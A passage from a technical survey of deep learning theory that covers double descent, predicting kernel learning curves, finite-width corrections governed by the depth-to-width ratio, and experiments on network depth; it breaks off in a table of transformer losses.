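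### Double descent

With equal eigenvalues, noise adds ε²/(1 − P/M) to the error, a term that grows without limit as P approaches M. For 800 components and a noise variance of 0.1, the test error rises from 0.7 with 400 examples to 1.1 with 720, where the model does no better than one that always predicts zero. With 1,600 examples, the error is 0.2.

The formula also covers the usual form of double descent, in which the model grows while the training set stays fixed. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, the noise variance is again 0.1, and the target consists of 100 equally strong components with a total size of 1. The model grows by adding these 100 components first, then others that are absent from the target and have very small, equal eigenvalues. Target components that the model still lacks act as extra noise.

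| Components in the model | Test error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.20 |
| 950 | 2.0 |
| 1,050 | 2.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 0.11 |

With fewer than 1,000 components, the model cannot fit the data exactly, every component it contains has a learned fraction of 1, and the factor in front is P/(P − M). With more than 1,000, it fits the data exactly. The 100 useful components still take up about 100 of the 1,000 units of learning, and the other 900 go to the useless components. If there are 950 useless components, each has a learned fraction of 0.95, and the model fits the noise and makes large errors. If there are 99,900, each has a learned fraction of 0.009, and the noise is spread across so many components that it barely affects predictions. The very large model is then as accurate as a model with only the 100 useful components, without anyone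 having to identify them.

In a linearized network the gradients supply the components, so the number of components can grow with the number of weights. The infinite-width limit lies at the far end of the table. The peak occurs only if the eigenvalues end or drop sharply near the P-th, as Simon, Dickens and colleagues point out. If the eigenvalues decay smoothly, part of the learning always goes to components further down the list, which guards against the peak. A penalty on large functions (a ridge) has the same effect. Canatar and colleagues calculated the best ridge for equal eigenvalues and found that it removes the peak for any amount of noise.

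Theory therefore fully explains double descent for linear regression and kernels, but not yet for deep nonlinear networks, where Huang and Deng consider a complete theory still out of reach.

### Predicting learning curves for real images

The Gaussian assumption behind the formula is false for photographs, so only experiments can show whether the formula works for them. Canatar and colleagues tested it with the tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer on two tasks, telling the digits 0 and 1 apart and telling 8 and 9 apart. They computed the eigenvalues and target coefficients numerically from the images and compared the predicted errors with the average of 50 runs. The curves agreed closely, and the error fell faster for 0 and 1. The eigenvalues were almost the same in both tasks, but more of the target for 0 and 1 lay in the components with the largest eigenvalues. The formula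 also matched the errors of a Gaussian kernel (one that depends only on the distance between inputs) on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including the peak that appeared when they added noise of variance 0.5 to the labels.

These tests used kernel regression, but Simon, Dickens and colleagues also trained real networks, with four hidden layers of 500 neurons, on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The formula predicted the networks' test errors well, and in one experiment it remained accurate at widths down to 20. That is surprising for a theory of infinite width, though the tasks were small and simple enough for a fixed kernel to learn.

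Both groups had to compute the eigenvalues from a large kernel matrix, so their predictions didn't explain why the eigenvalues had those values. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) avoided this step in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* by approximating the images with a Gaussian distribution that has the same covariances. Let γ₁, γ₂, … be the variances of the data along its principal directions, the uncorrelated directions in which the images vary most. The eigenfunctions are then approximately Hermite polynomials, a family that is orthogonal under a Gaussian distribution, with one variable for each direction. The eigenvalue of a polynomial of degree d is a constant c_d, which depends on the kernel, multiplied by a direction's γ each time that direction occurs in the polynomial's leading term. If the first two variances are 0.5 and 0.1, the product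 of the first two directions has eigenvalue 0.05c₂, and the polynomial that squares the first has eigenvalue 0.25c₂. Kernels therefore learn low-degree functions of the most variable directions first.

For each task, Karkada and colleagues used 80,000 labelled images to measure how strongly 30,000 of these polynomials occur in the target. They then predicted entire learning curves without building a kernel matrix. The predictions matched experiments on CIFAR-5m (over five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10), photographs of house numbers and shrunken ImageNet pictures. The tasks included separating vehicles from animals and odd digits from even ones. The predictions meet the first section's standard for a derivation because nobody adjusted the measured quantities to fit the error curves.

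For some kernels, including the tangent kernel of a ReLU network, the approximation requires data that vary in many directions. Karkada and colleagues partly evened out the variances in the ImageNet data and scaled every image to the same length before applying it. The approximation was less accurate on MNIST, although its images are simpler than ImageNet's, and on a table of mushroom characteristics. Both datasets have distributions further from Gaussian.

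The same eigenvalues also partly predict how networks learn when a fixed kernel does not describe them. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks on one polynomial at a time, with the networks set up so that their hidden layers changed substantially. The networks learned the polynomials in the predicted order, but the training time grew as 1/√λ, rather than as 1/λ as it does for a fixed kernel. A polynomial with a hundredth of the eigenvalue therefore took about ten times as long to learn, instead of a hundred times.

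### Where real networks depart from the kernel

Width alone does not guarantee that the kernel description holds. Canatar and colleagues trained a network with 50,000 hidden neurons on inputs with only 25 dimensions. Its learning curve matched the kernel's for small training sets but deviated from it for large ones. The theorem, like the Gaussian process result, does not cover training sets that are large compared with the network.

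Depth matters as well. Seleznova and Kutyniok measured the kernels of ReLU and tanh networks with 50 to 500 neurons per layer, drawing 200 random networks for each setting. In the ordered phase the kernel was nearly the same in every draw, and training changed it little at any depth. In the chaotic phase it varied greatly between draws, by an amount that grew exponentially with the depth-to-width ratio, and training changed it more in deeper networks. On the critical line the random variation was smaller but still noticeable. This is awkward for the theory, because it holds best in the ordered phase, where deep networks are very hard to train. (The next section takes up the corrections for finite width.)

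How well a fixed kernel classifies photographs, compared with a trained network, depends on the architecture. The related Gaussian process, which also uses a fixed kernel, beat trained multilayer perceptrons on CIFAR-10. But in 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues calculated the exact tangent kernel of a deep convolutional network and found that it classified 77% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about six percentage points less than the corresponding finite network without batch normalization.

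In 2022, Nikhil Vyas and colleagues found a discrepancy more serious than a constant gap of six points. In realistic settings, the test error of finite networks fell as a steeper power of the training set size P than the error of their tangent kernels, so the gap widens with more data. Suppose a kernel's error falls as P^(−0.2) and a network's as P^(−0.4). Halving the error then takes 32 times as much data for the kernel and less than six times as much for the network. (A later section covers where such exponents come from.) A theory that predicts the wrong exponent cannot explain why large networks benefit so much from large datasets.

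The likely cause is that Θ, like K, does not depend on the answers. For inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, a rotation-invariant kernel, such as that of a multilayer perceptron, gives the same eigenvalue to all orthogonal patterns of a given degree. In 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, there are about 308,000 patterns of degree two. The kernel must divide its units of learning equally among them, even if the target depends on a single direction. A network whose hidden neurons can align with that direction needs far fewer examples, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues cite several proofs of this advantage.

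Simon, Dickens and colleagues give an extreme case, the parity function, which depends on whether a string of d symbols, each 1 or −1, contains an even or odd number of 1s. For odd d, any rotation-invariant kernel trained on P examples, with P below 2^(d−1), has an error of at least (1 − P/2^(d−1))². With 31 symbols, lowering the error from 1 to 0.25 takes more than 500 million examples. This bound applies only to kernels, but parity is also hard for many other methods.

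Programmers can also avoid the fixed kernel by scaling the weights differently. The strongest remaining case for the kernel as a description of real training is fine-tuning, which takes a language model already trained on a large body of text and trains it a little more for a particular task. The weights may then move so little that the first-order expansion is accurate. In 2023, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues tested 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often behaved like kernel regression if a prompt turned the task into predicting a missing word. Simon, Kunin and colleagues, writing in 2026, cite this work and a 2025 study by Ren and Sutherland as evidence that fine-tuning is nearly linear.

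Fine-tuning behaved linearly often but not always in these studies, and 14 tasks with small training sets do not settle what happens in longer fine-tuning. The kernel also differs from the one that Jacot and colleagues derived. Its gradients come from a trained model, so it already contains whatever features the model learned from its original text, and the recursion for random networks cannot be used to compute it. Even if fine-tuning turns out to be linear throughout, the theory would still have to explain how the earlier training produced such a useful kernel.

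## Finite width: the effective theory and the depth-to-width ratio

The infinite-width kernels K and Θ are fixed before training starts, so they cannot describe a network whose hidden layers adapt to the task. Real networks have finite width, and their kernels change during training. In their book, which grew out of research with the mathematician Boris Hanin, Roberts and Yaida treat the effect of finite width as a small correction to the infinite-width result. Physicists call this method perturbation theory and use it when a problem they can solve differs only slightly from the one they want to solve. Here the small quantity is 1/n, where n is the width.

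### Which derivatives matter

The calculation starts from the series for the trained function f(θ*) in the first section. At infinite width, only f and its first derivatives with respect to the weights contribute, which is why the linearized network was exact there. For finite width, Roberts and Yaida expand the probability distribution of the trained function in powers of 1/n:

p(f*) = p₀(f*) + p₁(f*)/n + p₂(f*)/n² + …

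Here p₀ is the Gaussian distribution for an infinitely wide network, and the book's main task is to compute p₁. The second and third derivatives of f contribute to p₁, while the fourth and higher derivatives contribute only at order 1/n² or smaller. So f and its first three derivatives are enough to compute p₁.

At infinite width, a random network's outputs are statistically independent of its gradients, and the fully trained function does not depend on the details of the learning algorithm. The first correction, at order 1/n, also makes the outputs correlate with the gradients and the trained function depend on the algorithm, as in real networks.

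Stopping after the first correction limits how many numbers the theory needs. Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, argues that theories in physics are useful because they are sparse, meaning that they have far fewer parameters than there are experiments to predict. If N quantities can interact in any combination, there are about 2ᴺ possible interactions, and measuring them all is no better than recording the outcome of every experiment. If at most four can interact at a time, the number grows only as N⁴. The first correction has this form, so for N inputs it needs about N⁴ numbers, while the Gaussian description needs about N². With 1,000 inputs, the correction needs a trillion numbers and the Gaussian a million, so even this truncated theory is hard to apply to a real dataset.

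### Why depth enters as L/n

Corrections of order 1/n add up from layer to layer, so in a deep network they can matter even when each layer has a thousand neurons. Roberts and Yaida show this with a deep linear network, which is a multilayer perceptron without activation functions. Here the network also has no biases, and every weight has variance 1/n, the critical value.

Let Q be the average of z² over the n neurons of one layer. If we hold that layer fixed, the weighted sums z′ᵢ in the next layer are independent Gaussian numbers with variance Q. The average of their squares, Q′, has mean Q, so the signal keeps its size on average. To see how much Q′ varies, we need the mean of its square, which contains n² products of the form z′ᵢ²z′ⱼ². The n products with i = j have mean 3Q², because the fourth power of a Gaussian number averages three times the square of its variance. All the others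 have mean Q². Therefore

E[Q′²] = (3n + n(n − 1))/n² × Q² = (1 + 2/n) Q²

In every layer, the mean of Q² grows by the factor 1 + 2/n while the mean of Q stays the same. The fourth moment of a single neuron's weighted sum (the average of z⁴) grows by the same factor. Divide this fourth moment by the value for a Gaussian of the same variance. The result, the normalized fourth moment, is 1 in the first layer and

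(1 + 2/n)^(L−1) ≈ e^(2L/n)

in layer L. For large networks, then, depth and width matter only through their ratio. The normalized fourth moment is about 1.22 at L/n = 0.1 and 7.4 at L/n = 1.

A value above 1 means that the weighted sums are no longer Gaussian and that neurons in the same layer are no longer independent. These neurons all share the same Q from the layer below, so if one has an unusually large z², the others probably do too.

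The size of the signal also varies from one random network to the next. The logarithm of Q is a sum of L independent random steps, each with mean about −1/n and variance about 2/n. In a deep network, the logarithm is therefore roughly Gaussian, with mean −L/n and variance 2L/n. For an input of size 1, this gives the following values.

| L/n | Normalized fourth moment | Median signal size Q | Range containing two-thirds of networks |
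|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.86 to 1.14 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.90 | 0.58 to 1.42 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.37 | 0.09 to 1.51 |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁸ | 0.00005 | 0.0000005 to 0.004 |

The mean of Q is 1 in every row, but at L/n = 10 a few networks with enormous signals account for nearly all of that mean. Only about one network in 80 has a signal of 1 or more. In the rest the signal has shrunk, usually to almost nothing. Critical initialization cannot prevent this, because it controls only the average over random draws.

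The order of the limits matters too. If the width goes to infinity at fixed depth, the normalized fourth moment goes to 1 and the network becomes Gaussian, but if the depth goes to infinity at fixed width, the moment grows without bound. In the third case, shown in the table, both go to infinity at a fixed ratio. Hanin and Mihai Nica studied this joint limit for networks with activation functions. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (Seleznova, 2026) explains that the average size of the signal remains stable in such networks even when depth is proportional to width, and that the effects of finite width appear mainly as fluctuations.

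### Activation functions and the three regimes

The same argument works for a ReLU network with critical weights if we replace z² with 2 ReLU(z)². Half of these terms are zero and the others are twice as large as before, so each term has variance 5Q² instead of 2Q². The normalized fourth moment then grows by a factor of 1 + 5/n in each layer.

For tanh there is no exact formula, but Roberts and Yaida worked out the first correction. Each layer adds about 2/n, as in the linear network. But tanh flattens large signals more than small ones, which reduces the deviations that have built up in earlier layers. In a deep network the total is 2L/(3n). For all these activation functions, then,

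normalized fourth moment ≈ 1 + νL/n

as long as νL/n is small. The constant ν is 2 for a linear network, 5 for ReLU, and 2/3 for tanh and other smooth functions, such as the sine, that become critical in the same way.

The value for tanh applies at one point on its critical line, where the biases are zero and σ_w² = 1. At finite width, the best choice becomes σ_w² = 1 + 2/(3n), a shift in the same direction as the one Caesar found. Further corrections are proportional to 1/n², 1/n³ and so on, and all become important as L approaches n. Roberts and Yaida point out that tuning a network this finely soon takes more precision than computers use to store the settings.

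Roberts and Yaida distinguish three regimes of the depth-to-width ratio L/n. When L/n is close to zero, the infinite-width description is accurate, but the network does not learn features, however many layers it has. When L/n is small but not negligible, neurons interact weakly, and the infinite-width description with its first correction should be accurate. When L/n is much larger than 1, the fluctuations are so strong that no average describes an individual network. They expect such networks to be untrainable, at least without residual connections.

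### How the kernel moves

The interactions that cause the fluctuations also let the kernel change during training. Θ is built from first derivatives of f, and a step of gradient descent changes these by an amount that depends on the second derivatives. With learning rate η, the change in one step is approximately

ΔΘ(x, x′) = −(η/P) Σ_μ [D(x; x′, x_μ) + D(x′; x, x_μ)] (f(x_μ) − y_μ)

D(x; x′, x″) = Σₖ Σₗ ∂²f(x)/∂θₖ∂θₗ × ∂f(x′)/∂θₖ × ∂f(x″)/∂θₗ

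Roberts and Yaida call D the differential of the neural tangent kernel. The answers y_μ appear in the formula for ΔΘ, so the kernel can now adapt to the task.

We can check this on the nine-constant network from the first section. For the input (3, 1), D is 22, the error is −1 and the learning rate is 0.01, so Θ should rise by 0.44 in one step. It rose by 0.46. Including D also improves the prediction for the output. With a fixed kernel, the predicted rise is 0.2275, and D adds ½ × 0.01² × 22 = 0.0011. The total of 0.2286 matches the actual rise to four decimal places.

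In a wide network D is small. The output of the one-hidden-layer network from the previous section carries a factor of 1/√n, so the second derivative with respect to a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights is about 1/√n, as is each of the two first derivatives. Each neuron therefore contributes about n^(−3/2) to D. The n contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum is about √n × n^(−3/2), or 1/n.

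Over many random draws, D averages to zero, although it is correlated with the network's outputs. D changes during training by an amount that depends on the third derivatives of f. This change also has an effect of order 1/n, so the theory must keep the third derivatives.

The kernel changes more in deeper networks. In the first layer D is zero, because the weighted sums there are linear in the weights. It becomes nonzero in the second layer and accumulates after that, so the change in the kernel depends on L/n, as the fluctuations do. Hanin and Nica proved a version of this for ReLU networks in 2019. If depth and width go to infinity together, Θ remains random and the first training step changes it. The kernel in the previous section is therefore fixed because the depth is held constant while the width grows.

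### An estimate of the best depth

A larger L/n brings more feature learning but also larger fluctuations between networks, so some intermediate ratio should be best. Roberts and Yaida estimate it without training any network or calculating a test error. They consider random networks given a single input, divide the output neurons into two groups, and calculate the mutual information between the groups, which is the average amount that observing one group reveals about the other. They take the best ratio to be the one that maximizes this mutual information.

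At infinite width the outputs are independent and the mutual information is zero. At finite width it follows from the entropy of the outputs, a measure of their total uncertainty. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance, so the nearly Gaussian outputs of a finite network have slightly less. The shortfall grows faster than the number of neurons, which means that two groups together are less uncertain than the sum of the two separately. The difference is the mutual information. For n_out outputs in two equal groups, it is

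I = (n_out²/32)(νL/n)² − (n_out²(20 + 3n_out)/192)(νL/n)³ + …

The first term makes I grow with depth, and the second eventually reduces it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best ratio:

r* = 4/((20 + 3n_out)ν)

With ten outputs, νr* is 0.08, so r* is 0.12 for tanh and 0.016 for ReLU. At a width of 1,000, that is about 120 layers for tanh and 16 for ReLU.

The argument for these depths is weak, though the depths sound reasonable. The calculation uses no dataset or task. Roberts and Yaida justify the criterion by intuition and by analogy with methods that maximize mutual information to learn from unlabelled data. Even at the best ratio, the two halves of a ten-neuron output layer share only about a hundredth of a bit. Roberts and Yaida acknowledge that this value may seem small and note that it describes the network before any learning.

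Truncating the series is another problem. At the maximum, the second term is always two-thirds as large as the first, so the neglected terms could easily move the maximum. Roberts and Yaida consider the estimate justified as long as νr* is small, as it is here. But the coefficients grow with the number of outputs, and the formula gives strange results when there are many. For ImageNet's thousand classes and a width of 1,000, it gives an optimal depth of two layers for tanh and about a quarter of a layer for ReLU.

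By this criterion, tanh networks should be able to be 7.5 times as deep as ReLU networks of the same width, whatever the number of outputs, because that is the ratio of their values of ν. Only experiments on trained networks, the subject of the next section, can show whether the criterion is related to performance.

### Why residual connections allow more depth

Very deep plain networks often have higher training error than shallower ones, even though the extra layers could in principle just copy their input. Roberts and Yaida suggest that L/n is too large in such networks, and that residual connections help by raising r*.

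In their version, each layer computes

z′ = (output of the ordinary layer) + γz

where γ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old signal the layer copies. To keep the network critical, the weight variance must shrink by the factor 1 − γ². Each layer then adds less randomness, and ν falls:

ν = (2/3)(1 − γ⁴) for tanh

ν = (1 − γ²)(5 − γ²) for ReLU

Without residual connections γ is 0, and the formulas give the earlier values of 2/3 and 5. With γ² = 0.9, ten outputs and a width of 1,000, the estimated best depth rises from 120 to about 630 layers for tanh and from 16 to about 195 for ReLU. As γ approaches 1, ν approaches zero and r* grows without limit. (A later section covers the limits of very deep residual networks.)

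This fits an earlier proposal that a deep residual network behaves like a collection of many shallower ones, because a signal can skip most of the layers. Averaging over many paths would reduce the fluctuations.

Engineers usually set γ = 1. The network is then critical only if the ordinary layers contribute nothing, so a deep network still needs normalization or something similar. The analysis also implies that residual connections reduce the mutual information if a plain network's ratio is already below r*. Shallow networks should therefore be better without them, but this claim depends entirely on the mutual-information criterion.

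### Diagrams, transformers and recurrent networks

Deriving the corrections by hand takes a lot of algebra. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2026), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, simplified the work with Feynman diagrams, which particle physicists use to organize perturbation theory. In their diagrams, one kind of line represents a neuron's weighted sum and another represents a fluctuation of the kernel. The lines meet at points, and each point represents a known factor and a power of 1/n. To calculate an average, one draws every diagram that the rules allow at the chosen order, translates each into a formula and adds the formulas.

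Guillen and colleagues also wrote a program that evaluates the complete first correction for any set of inputs, which, as far as they know, nobody had done before. They tested it on random multilayer perceptrons with GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. For two different inputs, they compared the predicted average of K in the fourth layer with its average over a million random networks, and the predicted average of Θ with its average over 100,000. With the first correction included, the predictions matched the measurements at widths of about 20 and above. That is narrow for a theory that starts from infinite width, but the networks were shallow and untrained.

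They also proved that, in random networks, the weight variance that keeps signals and gradients stable at infinite width keeps the statistics of Θ from growing exponentially with depth, at every order in 1/n. For random ReLU networks, they proved that the average of Θ(x, x) needs no finite-width correction, although individual networks still differ from that average.

The approach extends beyond multilayer perceptrons. In 2023 Emily Dinan, Sho Yaida and Susan Zhang analyzed how signals and gradients pass through wide, deep transformers at initialization. They derived rules for scaling the initial weights and learning rates with width, and used them to train vision and language models. When a network is too complicated to analyze, Roberts and Yaida suggest treating each residual block as a black box. One could then measure how the block changes the size of signals in a small network and use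 the result to choose the settings of a larger one.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and applies the same weight matrix at every step, so the number of steps plays the role of depth. At infinite width, the signal is the same size as it would be with new random weights at every step. Seleznova found that at finite width n, this description fails after about √n steps, whereas in a feedforward network it lasts for a number of layers proportional to n.

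The proof covers linear recurrent networks whose weights are random complex numbers with variance 1/n. Seleznova derived an exact formula for the mean signal size at any width and any number of steps. After c√n steps in a very wide network, it becomes

mean signal size = (2/c²) sinh(c²/2)

where sinh(x) is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. At a width of 10,000, the mean signal is 4% too large after 100 steps, 80% too large after 200 and about ten times too large after 300. In a linear feedforward network with 300 layers of the same width, the mean does not change, and the size of the signal varies by only about 25% between random draws.

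The difference arises because a random matrix stretches some directions more than others. A recurrent network stretches the same directions at every step, while independent matrices stretch different ones. Gradients grow in the same way as they propagate back through the steps. The mean signal is at least as large with real weights as with complex ones. In Seleznova's simulations, recurrent ReLU networks amplified the signal faster than linear ones, but there is no proof yet for ReLU networks.

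These results matter for sequence models built from linear recurrences, such as state-space models, which are designed for very long inputs. Standard initialization keeps the signal stable only at infinite width, and it fails for these models once the sequence is much longer than √n.

### Is one correction enough?

The main objection to the programme is that a first-order correction may not describe strong feature learning. The series for f(θ*) works best when the weights stay close to their starting values, and Roberts and Yaida note that it needs more terms as the weights move further. At a width of 10,000, a correction proportional to 1/n changes the kernel very little. If training transforms the hidden layers, the neglected terms may matter more than the one the theory keeps.

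In the learning curves that Vyas and colleagues measured, the error of real networks falls as a steeper power of the number of training examples P than the kernel's error does. A correction that stays small cannot change that power, so the expansion must also break down in such cases when there is enough data.

Roberts and Yaida justify the truncation by arguing that L/n sets the size of the neglected terms and that this ratio is small in most networks used in practice. They present the first-order theory as the simplest model that includes interactions between neurons, feature learning and the influence of the learning algorithm. If it is not accurate enough, the same method gives the next correction.

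This defence is convincing for untrained networks, where exact calculations and measurements both support it. It is less convincing after training, because L/n does not account for the number of examples or the scale of the weights and learning rates. In the teacher-student experiment of the first section, the student's ratio was 0.01 in every run, but whether it learned features depended on the multiplier on its output. The ratio alone therefore cannot determine how strongly a network learns features.

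## Depth and width in trained networks: tests of the ratio

If the depth-to-width ratio L/n governs trained networks as well as random ones, networks with the same ratio should behave alike whatever their size, and depth should do less harm when fluctuations do not build up from layer to layer. Both predictions can be tested in small plain networks, for which the theory makes definite predictions. Most experiments on transformers are designed only to find the best shape, and the learning rate confounds the comparison. The best rate usually changes with depth, so a deep network trained at a rate that suits a shallow one looks worse than it is.

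### The critical line at finite width

At infinite width, a small difference between two inputs keeps its size from layer to layer if χ = 1. Caesar worked out what happens at width n. Let D be the mean squared difference between the weighted sums for two similar inputs. Each layer multiplies D by an average over n neurons, which fluctuates around χ. The logarithm of D therefore performs a random walk with one step per layer, as the logarithm of the signal size does. The logarithm of a fluctuating quantity is on average lower than the logarithm of its mean, so the average step is

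ln χ + a/n

with a negative constant a. For tanh with a bias variance of 0.05, a is −1.68, and each layer adds about 4/n to the variance of the walk.

As a simpler example of the effect, suppose that each layer multiplies D by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average of D over many networks stays the same. But a typical network gets about equal numbers of the two factors, so its D falls by about a quarter every two layers, to about 6% of its initial value after 20 layers. The average stays the same because a few networks get many more factors of 1.5 than of 0.5, which makes their D very large.

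At χ = 1, a typical finite network is in the ordered phase and needs a larger weight variance to preserve differences. For tanh at this bias variance, the critical weight variance rises from 1.76 to about 1.76 + 7.9/n at width n. At width 64, the formula gives an increase of 0.12, while Caesar's simulations gave 0.14. At widths of 256 and above, the two agreed within statistical error.

The average of D over networks behaves differently. On the infinite-width critical line it grows slowly, by an estimated 0.3/n per layer, so the weight variance that preserves it lies below 1.76. This settles an earlier dispute, in which calculations of averages had found no shift at first order in 1/n while simulations had found the transition at larger weight variances. The simulations followed single networks, which usually show the typical behaviour. The calculations expanded in powers of L/n, where a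 displaced critical point looks like an ordinary small correction until depth becomes comparable to width. Anyone who trains a single network should expect the typical behaviour.

Gradients follow the same walk back from the output, because a random matrix and its transpose stretch random vectors by the same factors. In tanh networks of width 64, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 0.08 of its value at the output on the infinite-width line and 0.83 on the shifted line. The first value matches the formula, which gives e^(−1.68 × 96/64) = 0.08. For the gradient of a real classification loss on MNIST images, the values were 0.08 and 0.81.

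The ratio also determined how much information a deep layer carries about the similarity of two inputs. Caesar sent 128 pairs of inputs through each random tanh network and estimated this information in bits. For small signals, the result depended on depth and width only through L/n and followed ½ log₂(1 + 1.2n/L), where 1.2 is a fitted constant. This gives about 0.9 bits per pair at L/n = 0.5 and about 0.25 bits at L/n = 3. The evidence that L/n is the right variable is therefore very good for untrained networks.

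### Training on the shifted line

Caesar next trained plain networks of width 64 with 32 or 96 layers (L/n = 0.5 or 1.5) and no normalization or residual connections. On MNIST, Caesar used a pilot run to choose the learning rate from three values, separately for each initialization and depth. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the search covered at least seven learning rates.

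Some of the networks used a rule that Caesar derived from the theory. It places a tanh network on the shifted critical line, at a point where the range of similarities among inputs shrinks by no more than a factor of e on the way to the output. That limit comes from measurements rather than a derivation. The rule also gives the first layer smaller weights than usual. For leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a constant instead of setting them to zero, the rule bases that constant on the network's depth.

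The table gives mean test accuracies after two passes through the MNIST data and ten through the Fashion-MNIST data.

| Initialization | MNIST, 32 layers | MNIST, 96 layers | Fashion-MNIST, 32 layers | Fashion-MNIST, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, σ_w² = 1, no biases | 94.4% | 71.3% | 86.6% | 69.3% |
| tanh, infinite-width critical line | 95.1% | 89.3% | 86.9% | 86.1% |
| tanh, shifted critical line | 95.2% | 90.3% | 86.9% | 86.0% |
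| tanh, orthogonal weights, σ_w² = 1 | 95.4% | 94.3% | 87.0% | 86.4% |
| tanh, orthogonal weights, shifted line | 95.8% | 95.5% | 87.4% | 87.3% |
| ReLU, He initialization | 91.0% | 49.1% | 85.3% | 71.6% |
| Leaky ReLU, Caesar's rule | 94.0% | 92.5% | 86.4% | 85.0% |

(The 92.5% leaves out 21 of 100 networks whose training diverged.)

With the standard initializations in the first and sixth rows, accuracy fell steeply with depth even though each depth had its own learning rate, so a badly chosen rate doesn't explain the whole penalty. Most of the improvement came from choosing a good point along the critical line and from using smaller first-layer weights. Smaller weights take larger steps relative to their size, so part of the advantage is a learning-rate effect. The shift of the critical line doesn't explain the improvement, because the second and third rows differ only in that shift and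 their accuracies agree within the error. In a thousand paired runs with 32 layers on MNIST, networks with and without the shift both reached 95.1%, and those with it learned only about 4% faster.

Another search fits the shifted line better, though not conclusively. When biases start at zero, the predicted shift is larger and puts the critical weight variance at 1.31 for width 64, instead of 1. Caesar tried eleven values between 1/3 and 4 on Fashion-MNIST, and 1.19 and 1.41 worked best. But in a similar scan at width 32 on MNIST, accuracy stopped rising at about 1 + 2/n, then stayed level up to 1.5. Training seems to depend more on the variance exceeding some threshold than on it matching the critical value exactly.

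At L/n = 3, with 96 layers of 32 neurons, no tanh network with Gaussian weights trained well on MNIST. Initializing on the infinite-width line gave 68% accuracy, the shifted line 66% and the standard variance 31%. On the infinite-width line, the squared difference between inputs typically shrinks to 3% of its starting value over 96 layers. The shifted line avoids this, but at this width its signals are so large that the curvature of tanh makes the inputs too similar. Leaky ReLUs that multiplied negative numbers by 0.74 reached 89%, not counting the 22 of 100 runs that diverged, while the usual leaky ReLU reached 42%. A plain network with a ratio of 3 can therefore be trained if its activation function is close enough to linear.

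Only one pair of these networks allows a direct check that equal ratios give equal results. A network with 32 layers of 32 neurons and one with 64 layers of 64 neurons both reached about 93% accuracy on MNIST, while one with 32 layers of 64 neurons reached 95%. The theory predicts this, but Caesar trained the 64-layer network with only two random seeds and slightly different settings.

### Removing the fluctuations

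*Feature Learning and Generalization in Deep Networks with Orthogonal Weights* (Day, Kahn and Roberts, 2023) tested the second prediction with weights that suppress the fluctuations. Orthogonal weights preserve a vector's length, so the signal in a linear network has the same size in every layer and every random draw. The normalized fourth moment stays at n/(n + 2), slightly below 1, instead of growing with L/n.

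Day and colleagues showed that, to first order in 1/n, a tanh network settles at the same value if its biases are zero and σ_w² = 1. The signals in such a network shrink slowly with depth until tanh is almost linear. The ReLU removes about half of the outputs however small the signal is, and the length it removes varies from layer to layer, so the fluctuations in ReLU networks still grow in proportion to L/n.

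The statistics of the tangent kernel Θ behaved similarly in measurements on 100 random tanh networks. With Gaussian weights, nearly all of the statistics grew in proportion to depth, and at width 20 they grew exponentially once the depth exceeded the width. With orthogonal weights, they levelled off at about 20 layers in networks of width 20, and their growth was already slowing in networks of width 50, which had only ten hidden layers.

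They then trained tanh networks with 1 to 50 hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using widths of 30 and 100 on MNIST and 30 on CIFAR-10. With Gaussian weights, the test loss rose steadily with depth in the deeper networks. With orthogonal weights on MNIST, the loss stayed about the same from 20 layers on, as expected from the kernel measurements, while the CIFAR-10 results were noisier. Orthogonal weights helped ReLU networks only slightly, which also agrees with the theory.

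Day and colleagues scaled the learning rates of individual layers as Roberts and Yaida recommend, but used one overall rate for every depth, chosen mainly so that training neither diverged nor took too long. They report that other rates gave qualitatively similar results, but a single rate could suit deep orthogonal networks better than deep Gaussian ones. Caesar's Fashion-MNIST runs, which used a separate learning-rate search for each initialization and depth, largely remove this doubt. Raising L/n from 0.5 to 1.5 changed the accuracy of orthogonal networks on the shifted line only from 87.4% to 87.3%, which is within the error. Together the two experiments are the best evidence that accumulated fluctuations harm trained networks, at least plain ones.

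The kernel Θ also changed during training as the theory would suggest. In a network with five hidden layers of 30 neurons, it changed by about 10%. With 30 hidden layers and Gaussian weights, Θ oscillated strongly and varied by a factor of about two, and the network performed worse. With orthogonal weights, the deep network's kernel behaved much like the shallow one's. These were single runs, but they suggest that the extra change in the kernel at large L/n can be mostly noise rather than useful feature learning.

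The mutual-information estimate predicted the best depth poorly. For tanh networks of width 30 with ten outputs, r* gives 3.6 layers, and the lowest test losses came from three hidden layers on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10. At width 100 the estimate is 12 layers, but the best networks were clearly shallower. Orthogonal networks of width 30 also did best with three and four hidden layers, although the mutual-information argument gives no best ratio for them. The match at width 30 therefore looks like a coincidence. Orthogonal weights made extra depth less harmful in these experiments, but the best networks were still shallow.

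### Transformers trained at one learning rate

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss depends mainly on the number of weights and only weakly on the shape of the network. They also recommended how to divide computing power between larger models and more data. According to *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study of scaling in particle physics, later researchers revised that advice and traced the error partly to uneven tuning.

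In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) argue that shape matters a great deal and that most large language models are too deep. They trained 30 transformers with up to about seven billion weights. At width 512, the losses were as follows.

| Layers | Loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.945 |
| 8 | 3.543 |
| 16 | 3.435 |
| 24 | 3.468 |
| 32 | 3.441 |

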